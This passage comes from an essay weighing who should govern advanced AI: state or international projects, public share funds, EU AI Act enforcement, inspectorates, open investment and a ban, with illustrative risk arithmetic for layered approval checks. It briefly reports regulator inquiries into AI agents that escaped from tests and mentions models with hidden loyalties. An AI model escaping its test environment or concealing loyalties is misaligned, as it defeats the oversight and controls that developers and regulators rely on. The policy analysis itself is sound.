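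A government project suits someone who fears theft or an accident at a private firm more than abuse by a government. But Aschenbrenner admits that he is not confident it would be competent, and that hardly anyone has worked out its checks and balances. Both are serious weaknesses in a plan that gives one organisation so much power.

In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Daalder also wants government ownership, but he suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic, because he trusts the EU's commitment to regulation and safety. Anthropic's founders would have to agree, since they can outvote its other shareholders. The US government can also block a foreign takeover on national security grounds, and even after a sale it would have authority over Anthropic's American staff and data centres. Someone who trusts the EU more than the United States would therefore still depend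 on the United States.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one Western project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A merger would end the race between Western developers, although regulation could also slow that race. By pooling its computing power, the United States might get far enough ahead of China to pause later. But China might respond by merging its own developers. A single project could have better security, but it would be a more tempting target for spies.

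Hadshar and Davidson are more confident about the effect on power. Rival developers have the skill and motive to expose a hidden loyalty in a model, and a merger would leave fewer outsiders able to do so. The project would also have no competitors forcing it to sell its best models, so its leaders could keep them for themselves. The government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, but it could also withdraw that permission. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project would probably do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain.

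### Public shares without public control

A government can take a share of an AI company's profits without running the company. Kalash proposes that a separate public fund hold the government's shares, with its voting rights capped or suspended, so that the ministries that regulate and buy AI do not also act as owners. The fund could pay for worker retraining or public computing power. He would also rule out automatic bailouts and any exemption from competition or liability law.

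These rules would reduce the conflict of interest, but the firm would still decide whether to delay a dangerous model, and a fund without votes could not overrule it. In the earlier example, a six-month delay cost shareholders $20 billion and cut the world's expected losses by $50 billion. A government with a 5% stake would lose $1 billion from the delay, which is a fairly weak reason to oppose it. Partial ownership therefore suits someone who is satisfied with how the firm and its regulators handle safety and mainly wants citizens to share the gains.

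### Private firms under the EU's AI Act

People who trust firms to build AI but not to judge its safety may want a public authority to check them. The European Commission's AI Office has had this power since August 2, 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three steps the office can take. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code and help from independent experts. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer offers a remedy, the Commission can make it legally binding.

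The European Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers only if discussions fail. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

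On November 6 the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about agents that had escaped from tests, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires. But the Commission still did not know how many there had been or which had happened in Europe, and it had learned of some from the press.

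The law may also apply too late. Some lawyers think it does not cover models that are still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the Commission would not apply the rules during tests, but would if a model escaped and affected the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, Europe could punish a developer after an escape but could not require precautions during the test. Companies may challenge even this reading in court.

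Staffing is another weakness. In May Christoph described the unit for the riskiest models as small, and cited a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that, in late November, civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

California's 2025 law has much smaller penalties than Europe's. A developer with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion in Europe, but at most $1 million per violation in California. As passed, the California law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. It does not require them to hire an outside auditor.

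### Inspectors and joint laboratories

People who do not trust any one country to oversee AI may prefer an international inspectorate. Ho and colleagues describe a version in which firms and governments would keep their systems, while a new organisation would set standards, help countries meet them and perhaps check compliance. Members could refuse to import AI from countries the organisation had not certified. The record of nuclear inspection suggests that this works only if governments act on what inspectors report.

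International standards take a long time to agree, so Ho and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of countries might deal with urgent risks first. A country may also refuse to join because it fears others will cheat in secret, or that inspectors will pass its secrets to an adversary.

Another proposal is a joint laboratory for safety research, similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory. It would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. But firms might not provide enough access, and the laboratory could draw safety researchers away from the firms whose models most need their attention. It also would not stop others from building dangerous systems.

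A joint project could instead build the most capable AI itself. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Hadshar cite as a precedent Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes but needed other members' support for important decisions. Intelsat's satellites covered every continent by 1969. The United States could have built a network alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries in its rivalry with the Soviet Union.

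MacAskill adapts this model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough for most decisions. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of at least six of the nine founders.

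Half of the data centres would be in the United States, so the other members would have to trust it not to seize them. MacAskill would reduce that risk by giving every founder's leaders access to switches that could shut the data centres down. He would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures would make a seizure less useful, but a founder could threaten to shut down the project to get its way in another dispute.

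Most of the world's people live in countries that would have little say in the project. MacAskill would offer those countries a share of the profits and cheap access to AI if they stopped training frontier models. He would invite China to join, though not as a founder, and China might prefer to race. He tentatively thinks the project is the best feasible option, but he worries that it would be more bureaucratic and concentrate more power than well-regulated private development.

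### Open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AI with companies but encouraging people and governments everywhere to buy their shares. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell. Some data centres could be abroad, and those in America could stop working unless enough foreign governments kept sending a coded signal. Bostrom thinks established property law may be more reliable than a new treaty, especially if powerful people stand to lose money when a government breaks that law.

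He argues that this would be fairer than an American national project. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's population. If its citizens owned the project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to almost 1 when one person owns everything, would be:

1 − 0.042 = 0.958

Bostrom estimates the figure for share ownership worldwide at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal. But the measure leaves out voting power, which companies can reserve for their founders. People with no shares would also bear the risk of a catastrophe.

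Foreign investors might have less reason to support a rival project at home, though Bostrom accepts that their present stakes are too small to end the race. Investors with enough influence to prevent a seizure could also resist an expensive safety rule. If AI advances too fast for ordinary regulation, he expects officials and companies to work very closely, which would increase the danger of capture.

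### A ban for people who trust no steward

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion for an international ban on developing superintelligence. He thinks it would be dangerous in anyone's hands because nobody knows how to control it. He also thinks countries could detect violations by monitoring chip supplies and large data centres, and respond with sanctions and export controls. In 2025 people as far apart politically as Susan Rice, a former Democratic national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, called for a prohibition.

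Even a successful ban would require each country to trust that the others were not training a system in secret, and that powerful members would enforce the ban on themselves. Miotti compares such a ban with nuclear non-proliferation, but that effort did not stop every country from acquiring weapons, and a single violator might be enough to defeat a ban on superintelligence. He also warns that monitoring could fail within a few years, as training a superintelligence comes to need less computing power.

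A ban on superintelligence would still allow systems such as Mythos Preview. Someone would have to guard those systems and decide who may use them. A supporter of the ban therefore also needs a governance design for the AI it permits.

### Comparing stewards with numbers

Suppose the chance of a catastrophic accident is 6% if a firm holds the most dangerous AI and 3% if a state does, because the state has better security. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophic abuse is 1% for the firm and 5% for the state. If accident and abuse never happen together, the total chance of catastrophe is 7% for the firm and 8% for the state.

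An international body would have a total risk of only 4%, but it has a 60% chance of forming. If it does not form, the risk is 10%, because developers have raced on without rules while governments negotiated. The risk of attempting to create the body is:

0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 10% = 6.4%

These are invented figures, but they show how a small change in one estimate can change the choice:

| | Firm | State | International body |
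|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates | 7% | 8% | **6.4%** |
| State's chance of abuse falls from 5% to 3% | 7% | **6%** | 6.4% |
| Body's chance of forming falls from 60% to 40% | **7%** | 8% | 7.6% |

In the second row, the state's risk of abuse falls, perhaps because courts and legislative oversight are stronger. In the third row, the firm is safest, even though the international body would still be the best steward if it existed. With these figures, trying to create the body is safer than leaving AI with the firm only if the attempt has a more than 50% chance of success.

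The result also depends on what happens during the negotiations. If governments regulated firms in the meantime, so that failure left a risk of 7% instead of 10%, the overall risk of making the attempt would be 5.8%, even with a 40% chance of success. Someone who favours an international body therefore has good reason to support national regulation now.

People may also disagree about which catastrophe is worse. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be twice as bad as an accident could count the risk of abuse twice. The firm would then score 8 and the state 13. If the state's chance of abuse fell to 3%, its score would be 9, and she would still choose the firm.

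### What a second check adds

Combining stewards can reduce the need to trust any one of them. Suppose a regulator and an outside evaluator must both approve a model, and each wrongly approves 5% of dangerous ones. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both approve a dangerous model is:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or 1 in 400

If the regulator and the evaluator both rely on the developer's own test data, or if the industry has captured both, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 5% of dangerous models, and the evaluator misses half of those that the regulator misses. Both then approve 2.5% of dangerous models, ten times as many as if their mistakes were independent. If the evaluator always repeats the regulator's mistakes, the figure is 5%, and the second check adds nothing. To keep the checks independent, a government could give them separate funding and their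 own access to the model, and prevent the developer from choosing either.

A second check also blocks more safe models. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, and each checker independently blocks 10% of the safe ones. On average:

| | Dangerous models approved | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 5 | 90 |
| Two independent checks | 0.25 | 171 |
| Two checks that share half their misses | 2.5 | 171 |

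If the two checks make independent mistakes, the second stops 4.75 more dangerous models and blocks 81 more safe ones. It is worth having if approving a dangerous model does more than about 17 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. If the checks share half their misses, that threshold rises to about 32 times. A model that could help someone start a pandemic easily exceeds either threshold, but an ordinary chatbot might not, so governments could reserve double approval for the most dangerous models.

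Deadlock can be dangerous. If hackers are attacking hospitals and two authorities disagree about letting defenders use a powerful model, the attack will continue while they argue. Intelsat had a rule for breaking deadlocks. Important decisions normally needed the American votes plus 12.5% from other members. For some decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the European members could delay these decisions but not block them forever.

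An AI project could use a similar rule with a shorter deadline for emergency defence. It should not relax the rule for publishing a model's weights, because publication cannot be undone. Either authority could also be allowed to order a pause on its own, but both would have to agree before work resumed. This would prevent a captured regulator from keeping a dangerous project running by itself, though it would also let an overcautious one keep a useful project stopped.
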